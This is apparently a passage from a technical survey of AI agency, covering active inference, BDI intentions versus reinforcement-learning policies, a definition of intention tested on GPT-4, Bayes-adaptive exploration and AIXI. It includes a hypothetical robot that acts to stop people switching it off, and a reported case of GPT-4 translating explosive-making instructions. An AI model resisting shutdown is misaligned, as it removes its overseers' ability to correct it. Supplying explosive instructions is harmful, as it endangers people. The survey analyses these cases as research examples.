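| Connect Four, random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

### Treating one's own actions as evidence

A sequence model can also go wrong even when it isn't given a target return. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) imagine two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

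Now the model acts in the expert's place, without information about where the prize is. It picks each box half the time, as the expert did. But after picking box 1, it predicts with certainty that the prize is there, because the chosen box always held the prize in its data. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The expert's choice was evidence of the prize's location because the expert knew where the prize was, whereas the model's choice was random.

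The remedy comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, which distinguishes seeing an action from performing it, written do(a). If θ is the hidden fact and o the observation that follows, the two updates are

after seeing a: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

after doing a: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The second update drops P(a | θ), the evidence from the choice of action, so an agent can learn only from the effects of its actions.

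Ortega and colleagues tested both updates on a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time. Suppose the model starts by giving each arm a 20% probability of being the best, then pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The probability for arm 3 should fall to about 8%. If the model counts its own pull as evidence, the probability instead rises to 33%, despite the loss. In three printed runs of 20 pulls with this error, the model settled on the best arm once and on a wrong arm twice. In all three runs with the correct update, it ended up pulling mostly the best arm.

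Ortega and colleagues argue that setting a goal, such as a target return, is an action too, so an agent that conditions on the target infers something false about the world. They apply the same argument to language models, which receive their own earlier output in the same form as the user's words. They imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the correction that it's tacos, and then goes back to cheeseburgers because it treats its own earlier sentence as evidence.

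The two updates agree if the model's observations reveal what the expert knew, as a full view of the road may do for a driver. Otherwise, Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training while an expert reports what they would have done at each point. This requires an expert who is available to answer. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered it an open problem to learn the right update from recordings alone.

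### Active inference

Active inference applies the inferential view to perception and learning as well as action. It grew out of the free energy principle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, which describes living systems as if they were keeping the surprise of their observations low. Surprise is −log p(o), where o is an observation, and it is usually too hard to compute. The agent instead minimises variational free energy, which is never lower than surprise:

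F = E[log q(x) − log p(o, x)]

Here q is the agent's belief about the hidden state x, p is its model, and E is an average over q. The free energy F is lowest when q is the Bayesian posterior, so an agent that adjusts q to reduce F approximates a Bayesian update.

To act, the agent needs a goal. Active inference expresses it as a prior over observations, p̃(o), which gives a high probability to whatever the agent "prefers" to observe. The agent then scores each plan u, a sequence of actions, by its expected free energy:

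G(u) = −E[log p̃(o)] − E[D(q(x | o, u) ‖ q(x | u))]

The agent favours plans with a low G. The first term is low when the plan leads to preferred observations. D in the second term measures how much an observation would change the agent's belief, so plans that provide more information also have a lower G.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use a T-shaped maze that shows the second term at work. One arm contains cheese and the other gives a shock, and a cue tells the agent which is which. Entering an arm traps the agent there. The agent plans only one step ahead. Suppose that, apart from a constant, log p̃(o) is 2 for cheese, −2 for a shock and 0 for the cue. Each arm averages 0, the same as the cue, so preferences alone give no reason to visit the cue. But the cue also provides one bit of information, worth log 2 or about 0.69. If the agent picks plans with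 probability proportional to exp(−G), it visits the cue half the time and each arm a quarter of the time. (Entering an arm also reveals where the cheese was, but the model doesn't count this.)

An agent that plans two steps ahead needs no information term here, because going to the cue and then to the cheese is worth 2, while entering an arm at once averages 0. This is also why the parcel robot looked. The information term makes the most difference when an agent can't plan far enough ahead to see how it will use what it learns. But the term rewards learning about any hidden state in the model, even if that state doesn't matter to the goal. Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only information about the observations the agent has preferences over.

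### One account of perception and action

Proponents value active inference because it offers a single account of perception, learning and action. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls expected free energy a "fairly universal objective function". *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) lists established theories as special cases. An agent without preferences, for example, only seeks information. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) adds that active inference matches standard theories of information-seeking only under certain conditions, and otherwise also favours predictable observations.

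The two terms of G are in the same units, so they need no separate weight for curiosity, but the designer must still choose how strong the preferences are, which has the same effect. For example, if log p̃(o) for a shock in the maze were −0.5, each arm would average 0.75, and the agent would be more likely to enter either arm than to visit the cue.

A more basic objection concerns where the information term comes from. The usual argument is that an agent which minimises free energy now must also minimise it in the future, and that since the future is uncertain, it must minimise *expected* free energy. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, found that the conclusion doesn't follow. They extended variational free energy to future observations in the most direct way and called the result the free energy of the future, or FEF:

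FEF = E[log q(x | o) − log p̃(o, x)]

G = E[log q(x | u) − log p̃(o, x)]

The formulas differ only in their first terms. The FEF uses the belief after the observation, as ordinary free energy does, while G uses the belief before it. Subtracting one from the other shows that G equals the FEF minus the expected information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information gain term is "present by construction" and doesn't follow from minimising free energy.

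They go further and say that the FEF discourages exploration, because one way of splitting it into terms includes a penalty on information. Whether it does depends on how the preferences enter the model. With preferences over observations, as in the formula for G above, the FEF reduces to the goal term, and the one-step agent in the maze would be indifferent to the cue. In both cases, free energy alone gives the agent no reason to go to the cue.

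Millidge and colleagues don't object to an information term, and their own proposed objective includes one. This objective measures the distance between the future the agent predicts and the future it prefers, and it reduces to ordinary free energy for an observation that has already arrived. An agent could therefore use one objective for both perception and planning, which isn't possible with G.

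Nuijten and colleagues reply by changing the model and keeping the objective. They add three "epistemic priors", which raise the probability of plans that can lead to many different states, of states that give predictable observations, and of observations that are informative about the model's parameters. Minimising ordinary variational free energy in this enlarged model then amounts to minimising the average of G over plans plus a penalty for changing beliefs. This shows that an agent can plan by expected free energy using the same kind of inference it uses for perception, which is useful for anyone building one. It doesn't show that an agent must do so, because Nuijten and colleagues chose the priors to produce G. Valuing information is still a choice, now made in the model instead of the objective. The priors are also unusual because they depend on the beliefs the inference is still computing.

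Later work adds more conditions. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, designed a maze where a safe exit gives a reward of 0.33, the right goal gives 1 and the wrong one gives −1. Guessing between the goals gives 0 on average. A cue reveals the right goal but sends the agent to a random position, so its next moves must depend on where it lands. Only methods that combined an information term with plans of this kind solved the maze. This doesn't show that an information term is necessary, because the planners without one could let later actions depend directly on which goal was right, and so gained nothing from visiting the cue. A planner whose actions depend on its belief state, as the parcel robot's do, would benefit from the cue. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) reports that proper planning needs another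 correction, to cancel the reward for random actions that free energy includes.

### Tests against reinforcement learning

For years, researchers tested active inference mainly on small problems with hand-built models. *Scaling active inference* (2019) moved to larger tasks. The agent could fully observe the states in these tasks, so the experiments left out the term for gaining information about hidden states but kept the term for learning the model's parameters.

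The most ambitious comparison is *AXIOM* (2025), from researchers at the company VERSES and several universities. Their agent learns to play simple video games from pixels. It divides each image into objects, sorts them into types, and describes their movement with a small set of shared patterns, such as falling, sliding and bouncing. The model predicts an object's next pattern from its type, its distance to the nearest other object and the agent's action. When no existing pattern fits an event, the model adds a new one, and it occasionally merges redundant patterns. It updates its beliefs one frame at a time by variational inference, without gradient-based training.

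The agent did better than popular deep reinforcement learning models on ten games, with only 10,000 steps of play in each. The researchers designed the games themselves, with single-coloured shapes that move smoothly and rarely interact, as their model assumes. They acknowledge that they haven't tried the agent on the complicated control tasks common in reinforcement learning. The result is good evidence that built-in assumptions about objects speed up learning, but weaker evidence for expected free energy, because a reinforcement learning agent with the same model of objects might learn just as quickly.

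### A proposed measure of agency

In April 2026, Wilson, Friston and colleagues proposed using active inference to characterise agency in AI systems. They require that an agent's actions rest on beliefs and desires, follow rationally from its model of the world, and can be traced by an observer to its internal states. In active inference, the beliefs are the posterior over hidden states and the desires are the prior over observations, so an observer can inspect both.

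Wilson and colleagues measure agency using empowerment, the largest amount of information that an agent's choice of action can carry about its next observation. If n actions lead to n distinguishable results, empowerment is log₂ n bits. At the start of the maze, the left and right arms offer the same gamble, so the agent has two distinguishable options and its empowerment is 1 bit. After it enters an arm, its empowerment is 0 bits, because nothing it does makes a difference. After it visits the cue, it can tell all three actions apart and its empowerment is 1.585 bits. Wilson and colleagues call these levels intermediate, low and high agency, respectively. They argue that physical constraints are suitable for controlling systems with no agency, while systems with high agency need to be influenced through their preferences.

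The maze is a small demonstration for such a broad claim. The same agent moves from intermediate to low or high agency in one step, so the number seems to reflect its situation more than its nature. The number also depends on how the designer defines the observations. In a standard software version of the maze, every action produces a different observation from the start, so empowerment is already at its maximum. Wilson and colleagues also note a problem with counting only what an agent would actually do given its preferences. By that measure, a cheese-loving agent always scores 0 because it always makes the same choice.

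Their test of rationality is also hard to fail, because they hold that an active inference agent is always rational given its model, and attribute any odd behaviour to mistaken beliefs or unusual preferences. Dennett's lectern would pass the same test if we said it wanted to stay where it is. When a system is built as an active inference agent, its beliefs and preferences are at least written down and can be checked. A trained neural network's internal states have no such labels, so an observer would first have to establish which of them, if any, act as beliefs or preferences.

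## Representing intention

An agent can have clearly labelled beliefs and preferences and still lack intentions. "Intention" can mean either a commitment or an intended outcome. Someone who intends to paint a fence on Saturday has a commitment that lasts through the week and rules out other plans for that day. Someone who opens a window to cool a room has an intended outcome, the cooler room, which is the reason for the action. An intended outcome doesn't require a lasting commitment, since people often open windows without planning to in advance.

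### Intention as commitment

The philosopher Michael Bratman developed the best-known theory of commitment in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). A person can want both to paint the fence and to go hiking on Saturday, but can't sensibly intend to do both if there is only time for one. Once the person intends to paint, they have settled what to do on Saturday and can turn to new questions, such as where to buy the paint. Plans are therefore partial at first, and the planner fills in the details later.

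Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned part of this theory into logic in 1990. In their account, a committed agent keeps its goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never can. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed a logic for the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture, in which a program stores its beliefs, desires and intentions separately. Their paper *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (1991) represents the future as a tree of possible courses of events. The agent believes that certain branches are possible, has some of these as goals, and intends a smaller subset. A robot might believe that it can turn left or right, want any branch that ends with a delivery, and intend only those that begin with a left turn. The paper also shows how to convert a decision tree, with its probabilities and payoffs, into this form, so that the agent can choose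 its intentions by expected utility.

An optimal policy for an MDP contains no such commitment, because it selects each action from the current state alone. Suppose a parcel worth 10 is three steps to a robot's left and a toolbox worth 9 is three steps to its right. With a discount factor of 0.9, going for the parcel is worth 8.1 and going for the toolbox 7.29, so the robot goes left. After one step the values are 9 and 6.56, so it keeps going left and looks more committed to the parcel than before. But if someone then pushes it two steps to the right, the values become 7.29 and 8.1, and it heads for the toolbox.

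For this robot, switching is right. If an agent has already computed the best action for every state, committing to a plan can only match the policy or make the result worse. Commitment helps agents that can't compute that much. Suppose a parcel is ten steps away and deliberating takes as long as two steps. A robot that deliberates before every step takes as long as 30 steps to reach the parcel, while one that deliberates only once takes as long as 12. Bratman also stresses the need for coordination. A colleague can plan to meet the robot at the door only if it is likely to stick to its plan.

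### Intentions and policies in Tileworld

Researchers have compared the two designs in Tileworld, a grid where holes appear and disappear at random. In a simplified version, an agent scores by reaching the holes. An n × n grid has n² positions for the agent and 2^(n²) arrangements of holes, so a 4 × 4 grid has about a million states and a 20 × 20 grid has about 10¹²³.

In *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent* (Simari and Parsons, 2004), the largest grid with an exact MDP solution was 4 × 4. For larger grids, the researchers used approximations, such as a policy that considers only the three nearest holes. On a 7 × 7 grid, the best approximation reached more holes than a BDI agent, even when the latter could plan instantly. On a 20 × 20 grid, the BDI agent did far better when the holes changed slowly, and it never did worse.

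Simari and Parsons called their study preliminary and their approximations crude. On the large grid, the BDI agent could see every hole, while the MDP agents considered only the three nearest holes or a window extending three squares in each direction. The result shows how much an agent can lose by ignoring most of the world to keep its calculations manageable. A policy that uses a neural network to estimate values from the whole grid might do much better.

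Simari and Parsons (2006), in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, describe how to translate between the two designs. They define an intention as a state that the agent has committed to reaching. To extract one from a policy, they follow the policy from the current state, assume that every action has its most likely result, and stop at the first local maximum. That state is the intention, and the actions leading to it form the plan. To turn a plan into a policy, they assign rising values to the steps along its path, such as 1, 2 and 3, and use Bellman updates to fill in values for the other states, so that a robot that strays from the path can return to it.

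A policy built from one plan goes out of date when the agent changes its intention. Simari and Parsons note that a single policy could cover every case if it recorded what the BDI agent would decide in each state, but building it would take at least as much computation as solving the MDP. Such a policy also works only if the state determines what the agent intends. After the push to the right, a robot already committed to the parcel might still turn left, while one deliberating for the first time in the same spot would go right. To represent both, the MDP's state must include the current intention.

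### When to reconsider

A robot that never reconsiders its intentions will keep walking towards a parcel that someone has already taken. In 1988 Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack proposed an architecture with a filter that discards options incompatible with the agent's current intentions. An override lets some of these options through for deliberation, after which the agent may still keep its original plan. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, emphasises that the override must use fewer resources than deliberation, since otherwise the agent could deliberate all the time.

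In Pollack and Marc Ringuette's Tileworld agent, a new hole passes the filter if its score exceeds that of the intended hole by more than a threshold. Cariani objects that the score isn't always what matters. Suppose an agent has 95 points, wants to reach 100 as soon as possible, and is walking towards a distant hole worth 8. A hole worth 5 that appears right next to the agent would be the better target, but the rule filters it out if the threshold is 0 or more.

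Kinny and Georgeff compared agents that reconsider their intentions at fixed points. "Bold" agents, which reconsider only after completing a plan, did better when the world changed slowly, and "cautious" agents, which reconsider at every step, did better when it changed very fast. Cariani thinks such rules are too coarse, because the need to reconsider depends on what has changed, not just on how much time has passed.

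Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), let the agent choose its level of commitment while it runs. Schut, Wooldridge and Parsons, in *Reasoning about Intentions in Uncertain Domains* (2001), modelled the decision to reconsider as a POMDP. Cariani describes a simpler rule from the same line of research. The agent divides its average distance from all the squares on the grid by the estimated number of new holes since it last deliberated, and keeps its intention if the result is larger than the number of steps to the intended hole. If the average distance is 6 and the intended hole is four steps away, the agent carries on after one new hole (6/1 = 6) but deliberates after two (6/2 = 3). Cariani doubts that this rule estimates the value of deliberating well, because it ignores how much the holes are worth and how close the new ones are.

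He himself proposes that an agent should reconsider when an alternative is good enough in some respect that takes almost no effort to check. For example, a delivery robot could notice an "urgent" label without planning a new route. A designer would still need to choose which signs the agent checks and how strong they must be to trigger reconsideration.

Designers now apply the same ideas to agents built on language models. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) treats such an agent's active plans and queued tool calls as its intentions. "Adoption filters", such as feasibility checks or human approval, determine which goals become intentions, and "execution monitors" check whether circumstances still support them. A plan stored outside the model is easy to inspect, but the model's next action may not follow it.

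### Options and goal-conditioned policies

Reinforcement learning has its own ways to make an agent persist. In 1999 Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced options, which are courses of action that can last for many steps. An option has a set of states where it can start, an inner policy that selects actions while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. "Go to the north door" might start anywhere in a room, steer towards the door and stop on arrival. If the option o runs for k steps from state s and ends in state s′, its value is

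Q(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1)r_k + γ^k V(s′)]

The Bellman equation for options replaces k short steps with one long step, so an agent can learn and plan with options much as it does with single actions. Suppose a robot must cross five rooms, taking five steps in each, with four possible moves at every step. There are 4²⁵, or about a quadrillion, sequences of moves. If the robot instead chooses one of four doors in each room, there are only 4⁵, or 1,024, sequences of options.

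Sutton and colleagues also proved that an agent does no worse, and may do better, if it interrupts an option whenever switching to another has a higher value. An agent that can compare these values at every step therefore has no reason to commit to finishing an option. Persisting helps because it leaves the agent fewer decisions to consider, as with commitment in general.

A goal-conditioned policy, written π(a | s, g) for a goal g, can be slow to train because the agent seldom reaches a difficult goal by chance and so receives little useful reward. In 2017 Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues addressed this with hindsight experience replay. Suppose a robot told to reach room B ends up in room A. The method stores the attempt once as a failure to reach B and again as a success, with the goal changed to A and the reward recalculated, so the robot can learn how to reach A. In a test where an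 agent flips bits one at a time to match a target pattern, deep Q-learning alone could solve patterns of at most 13 bits, but with hindsight experience replay it could solve patterns of 50.

Relabelling can mislead an agent when chance affects the outcome, much as conditioning on a high return does. If an action leads to room A or room B with equal probability, each attempt becomes an example of reaching the room where it ended. The relabelled data make the action look reliable for reaching either room.

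Options and goal-conditioned policies each have some of the features of commitment.

| | BDI agent | Option | Goal-conditioned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it persists | Until it drops the intention | Until the option stops | As long as the goal input stays the same |
| When it considers alternatives | When the override lets one through | When the option stops | Outside the policy, when something sets the goal |
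| What happens if the usual means fail | It can make a new plan | The inner policy copes if it has learned how | The policy copes if it has learned how |
| Whether it checks new plans against old ones | Yes | No | No |

Some agents combine the two ideas. For example, a high-level policy picks a goal every ten steps, and a goal-conditioned policy pursues it in the meantime. Such an agent reconsiders its goal at fixed times, as Kinny and Georgeff's agents do, so Cariani's objection applies to it too.

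These devices do not define what counts as an RL agent's intention. *The Mirror Agent Model* (Persiani and Hellström, 2022) equates it with the agent's policy. This suits the paper's purpose of making behaviour easier for people to interpret, but a policy also covers situations the agent may never face and outcomes it doesn't aim for.

### Intended outcomes

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention by an agent's reasons for acting, so an agent can intend something without storing a commitment to it. In the simplest form of the definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed to follow from it too.

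In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to Bob, the garage is worth 40, and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage is then worth 60 to him, and doing nothing is worth 0. If he were guaranteed the payout anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100 and he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the payout. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and he would still start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew that he would.

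The definition therefore covers only what lawyers call direct intent. Indirect intent covers the almost certain side effects of an intended outcome. Someone who blows up a plane to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends the passengers' deaths. A harmful outcome can thus be unintended in Ward and colleagues' sense without being an accident.

Ward and colleagues refine the definition for cases where no single reason is enough. Suppose Alice donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 6, so donating is worth 6. Keeping the money would be worth 4 if one benefit were guaranteed anyway, and 8 if two were. Under the refined definition, an outcome is intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the other action at least as good, and no smaller part of that set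 would do so. Any two of the benefits form such a set, so Alice intended all three. The donation also signs her up for a newsletter, but she didn't intend that, because the newsletter is never a necessary part of such a set.

Their last refinement deals with chance. A recommendation system shows a user addictive content to keep them watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which the system records as watching. The system didn't intend this, because the user would have fallen asleep whatever was on. The full definition therefore guarantees outcomes only in a minimal set of settings, where a setting is one way that all the chance events might turn out. For a policy π and an alternative π′, the condition is

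E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with the outcomes Y fixed as under π in the settings W]

Here U is the agent's total utility, computed from the agent's own model of the world. Neither Y nor W may contain anything unnecessary. The agent's own model matters because people don't always know what they are doing. In another example, Louis is on his way to kill his uncle when he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him by running him over.

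Steps towards a goal also count as intended. Suppose a robot gets 10 points for fetching coffee and loses 1 point for each of three steps: getting beans, operating the coffee machine and preventing people from switching the robot off. The full plan scores 7. If the robot were certain to stay on, it could skip the third step and score 8, so it intended to stay on when it took that step. It doesn't need a separate goal of staying on, because it can't fetch coffee once it is switched off.

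A causal diagram can rule out some intentions. An agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of arrows leads from its decision to the outcome and on to its utility. Bob's decision leads to the payout, which affects his utility, but no arrow leads from the car damage to his utility, so he doesn't intend the damage. Such a chain isn't enough to show intention, however. If Bob would be sorry about the car, the diagram has an arrow from the damage to his utility, but he still doesn't intend the damage.

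Ward and colleagues say that their definition also captures commitment, because the agent chooses a whole policy and with it all its future decisions. This is weaker than commitment in Bratman's sense. The agent chooses once and cannot reconsider, so the model doesn't show how firmly it would stick to its plan.

### Inferring intentions from behaviour

An observer usually can't see an agent's utility or its model of the world. Ward and colleagues therefore propose testing the agent's behaviour by guaranteeing an outcome and checking whether the agent changes its policy. Psychologists use a similar test on rats. They deliver food whether or not a rat presses a lever, and if the rat then presses less, they infer that it had been pressing to get the food.

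The behavioural test gives the same answers as the definition based on the agent's own model if two assumptions hold. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning that its policy maximises expected utility after every possible change to the environment, and it must abandon its original policy whenever an alternative becomes equally good. A trained agent may not meet these strong requirements, because it may fail to notice that an outcome is guaranteed or keep acting out of habit. The test can also be too permissive. A thermostat would pass, because it turns off the heating if the room is certain to be warm anyway. Ward and colleagues accept that their test can attribute intent to a very broad range of systems, and say that it is more appropriate for systems that better fit the model of a rational agent.

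*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) looks for evidence of intention in an MDP policy by checking whether it reaches states where a goal is true. This is not enough to identify an intention, because Bob's fire leads to both the payout and the destroyed car.

Ward and colleagues applied their test to agents trained on the video game CoinRun, and then to OpenAI's language model GPT-4. In one demonstration, a user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical attention.

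In another example, GPT-4 was told to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if the user had mentioned an apple. When the instructions said that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", GPT-4 first steered the user towards "monkey" and then moved on. This fits how the definition treats instrumental steps, although the prompt supplied the goal and the condition, and told GPT-4 to reason its way to the goal.

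A third demonstration was ambiguous. GPT-4 translated instructions for making the explosive C-4 from French into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. A literal reading of the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it stopped helping once the user already knew how.

Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4, so its original translation was like Louis running over his uncle. Or it may have recognised them from the start, and the explicit mention made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. In that case, teaching the user may have been intentional. Under both explanations, the added sentence guaranteed the outcome and also changed what GPT-4 recognised or valued. If GPT-4 also refused a request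 that named C-4 without claiming any knowledge, the guarantee would probably not be the reason for the change.

GPT-4, released in 2023, is now several generations old, so these demonstrations are mainly useful as trials of the method. The difficulty with the C-4 example would also affect tests of newer models, because stating in the prompt that an outcome is guaranteed gives the model new text to interpret.

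## Adapting to new tasks and changing conditions

An agent can commit to a sensible goal and still do badly because it doesn't know how its surroundings work. A robot that starts work in a new building has to learn which corridors are blocked and which lifts are slow while it delivers parcels, and what it learned in spring may be wrong by autumn. It must also decide how much time to spend exploring the building.

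### Planning when the rules are unknown

Suppose the robot always knows where it is but doesn't know the transition probabilities or the rewards. Let θ stand for these unknown rules. The robot can treat θ as a hidden part of the state, start with a prior over its possible values, and update that belief after every step. The result is a Bayes-adaptive MDP. Each of its states combines an ordinary state s with a belief b about the rules, a pair that *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls a hyperstate. The formulation dates from work by Martin in 1967 and Duff in 2002, on which *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) builds. To predict the next step, the agent averages over the rules it considers possible:

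P(s′, r | s, b, a) = Σ b(θ) × p(s′, r | s, a, θ)

Bellman's equation applies to these combined states as it does to beliefs in any POMDP, so exploration becomes ordinary planning, like the parcel robot's decision to look. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that optimal exploration ignores uncertainty that doesn't affect future returns.

For example, an agent may face a slot machine with two arms. Arm A pays 1 with a known probability of 0.6 and otherwise pays nothing. Arm B pays 1 with an unknown probability, and at first every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After w wins and l losses on B, the chance of a win on the next pull of B is (w + 1)/(w + l + 2) by Bayes' rule. This is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after one win and 1/3 after one loss. Pulling A gives the agent no new information, so once it has good reason to prefer A, it will pull A for all the remaining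 turns.

| Pulls left | A every time | B first, then the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.133 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.783 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.433 |

Trying B first gives up 0.1 on average, since B's expected reward is 0.5 and A's is 0.6. The agent benefits in the half of cases where B wins, because it can then keep choosing B. If it starts with three pulls, a win raises the expected total for the remaining two from 1.2 to 1.367. That gain of 0.167 occurs half the time, so it averages 0.083, which is less than the 0.1 given up. If it starts with four pulls, a win raises the expected total for the remaining three from 1.8 to 2.067, so the average gain is 0.133, which is more than 0.1. An agent that considers only the next pull would never try B, however many pulls it had.

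With a very large number of pulls, the best policy earns close to 0.68 per pull. B is better than A with probability 0.4, and in those cases it pays 0.8 on average. Otherwise the policy settles on A, which pays 0.6 on average, so the expected reward per pull is close to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68.

A Bayes-optimal policy is best on average over the prior, but it can still go wrong on a particular machine. With four pulls, it abandons B if the first pull loses. If B really pays 90% of the time, this happens one time in ten, and the agent never learns that abandoning B was a mistake.

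According to *Knowledge is reward* (2021), putting the belief into the state lets standard reinforcement learning methods decide how much to explore. The difficulty is the number of possible beliefs. A belief about the slot machine is two counts, but if the robot can take four actions in a building with ten rooms, the transition table alone has 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 unknown probabilities, and the robot needs a distribution over all of them.

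### AIXI

A Bayes-adaptive agent can learn only those rules to which its prior gives some probability. In 2000 Marcus Hutter took the idea to its limit with AIXI, an agent whose prior covers every environment that a computer program can simulate. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice of action at step k in a single line:

aₖ = arg max over aₖ of Σ(oₖ, rₖ) … max over aₘ of Σ(oₘ, rₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

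The last sum covers every program q that outputs exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ when a universal computer runs it with the actions a₁ to aₘ as input. Each program is a complete hypothesis about the environment. A program ℓ bits long has weight 2^(−ℓ), so if programs of 20 and 23 bits both fit everything seen so far, the shorter one counts eight times as much. AIXI learns by dropping programs that contradict its history. It plans using the rest of the formula, which alternates between averaging over what the environment might do and choosing the best response, up to the final step m.

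*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's longer exposition, describes the agent as using standard decision theory, with a universal prior in place of the true but unknown probabilities. Ray Solomonoff developed this prior for prediction. Researchers have built heavily simplified versions of the agent, one of which learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

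No computer can run AIXI itself. Computing the last sum requires determining which programs reproduce AIXI's history. Some programs run for a long time without producing any output, and no general procedure can determine whether such a program ever will. An algorithm could add each program's weight as its output appears, but there would be no way to tell how much weight was still missing from the sum.

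Hutter called AIXI limit-computable, meaning that some algorithm gives a series of preliminary answers that eventually settles on the right one, although nobody can tell when. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI, as usually defined, is not limit-computable when its future is unlimited. One obstacle is that if two actions have exactly the same value, their estimated values may keep changing order, so the answer never settles. Another is that the usual definition of value assumes the agent survives for ever. With a different definition of value, and permission to choose any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best, the agent becomes limit-computable.

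AIXI may never recover from a bad prior, which is a more serious weakness for adaptation. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" prior that makes the agent follow an arbitrary routine. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the prior assigns about 91% probability to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the routine but gives a reward of 0 forever once it deviates. While the agent follows the routine, this world looks exactly like a normal one, so no observation can lower the 91%. The agent therefore expects an average reward of at most about 0.09 per step from deviating. If it expects slightly more than 0.1 from the routine, it will keep following it, even if another course of action would yield 1.

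Solomonoff's predictor doesn't have this problem, because it receives the same data whatever it predicts. Changing its prior (strictly, the universal computer that defines program lengths) adds at most a fixed number of errors on a computable sequence. AIXI, like the agent that gave up on arm B, sees only the results of the actions it takes. No sensible designer would choose the dogmatic prior, but milder forms of the problem are hard to rule out because nobody has found a principled way to choose a natural universal computer.

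Adding random exploration helps an agent adapt. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) describe AIQI, an agent that uses universal induction to predict its own future returns directly and occasionally acts at random. They prove that its value eventually stays within ε of the best possible, provided that its hypotheses include the true distribution of returns under its own behaviour. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, can guarantee this in every computable environment for ε below 1/4. But the guarantee compares the agent at each moment only with the best policy from that point on, so it doesn't rule out irreversible harm from exploration. A robot that falls down a lift shaft while exploring can still meet the condition if no policy would do any better after the fall.

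### Agents inside the world they model

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons from outside the game. AIXI is uncomputable but uses only computable hypotheses, so none of them can contain AIXI or another agent like it. AIXI's formula also assumes that nothing in the environment can alter how it chooses actions. A robot built this way couldn't represent the possibility that a falling shelf will damage the computer that controls it.

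The most direct fix is to predict actions and observations together with one universal distribution, as if the same kind of program had produced both. Wyeth and Hutter analyzed this approach in a very simple environment, where each observation copies the agent's last action. They proved that for some sequences of actions, the predictor never becomes certain of this rule. Rescaling its probabilities so that they sum to 1 solves the problem in deterministic environments. It is still unknown whether the agent would ever choose the sequences that cause the problem.

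Another repair uses a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. It answers at random when any definite answer would contradict itself. With such an oracle, an AIXI-like agent can belong to its own set of hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter favour this approach, partly because a limit-computable oracle exists. However, the agent still needs unlimited computation.

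*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that hold beliefs about whole "universes", each of which includes the agent. Such an agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and this changes what it does when it meets a copy of itself. Suppose two copies must each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the copy does, so an agent that treats its choice as independent of the copy's will defect. The copy will do the same, and each will get 1. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose, so it expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it cooperates.

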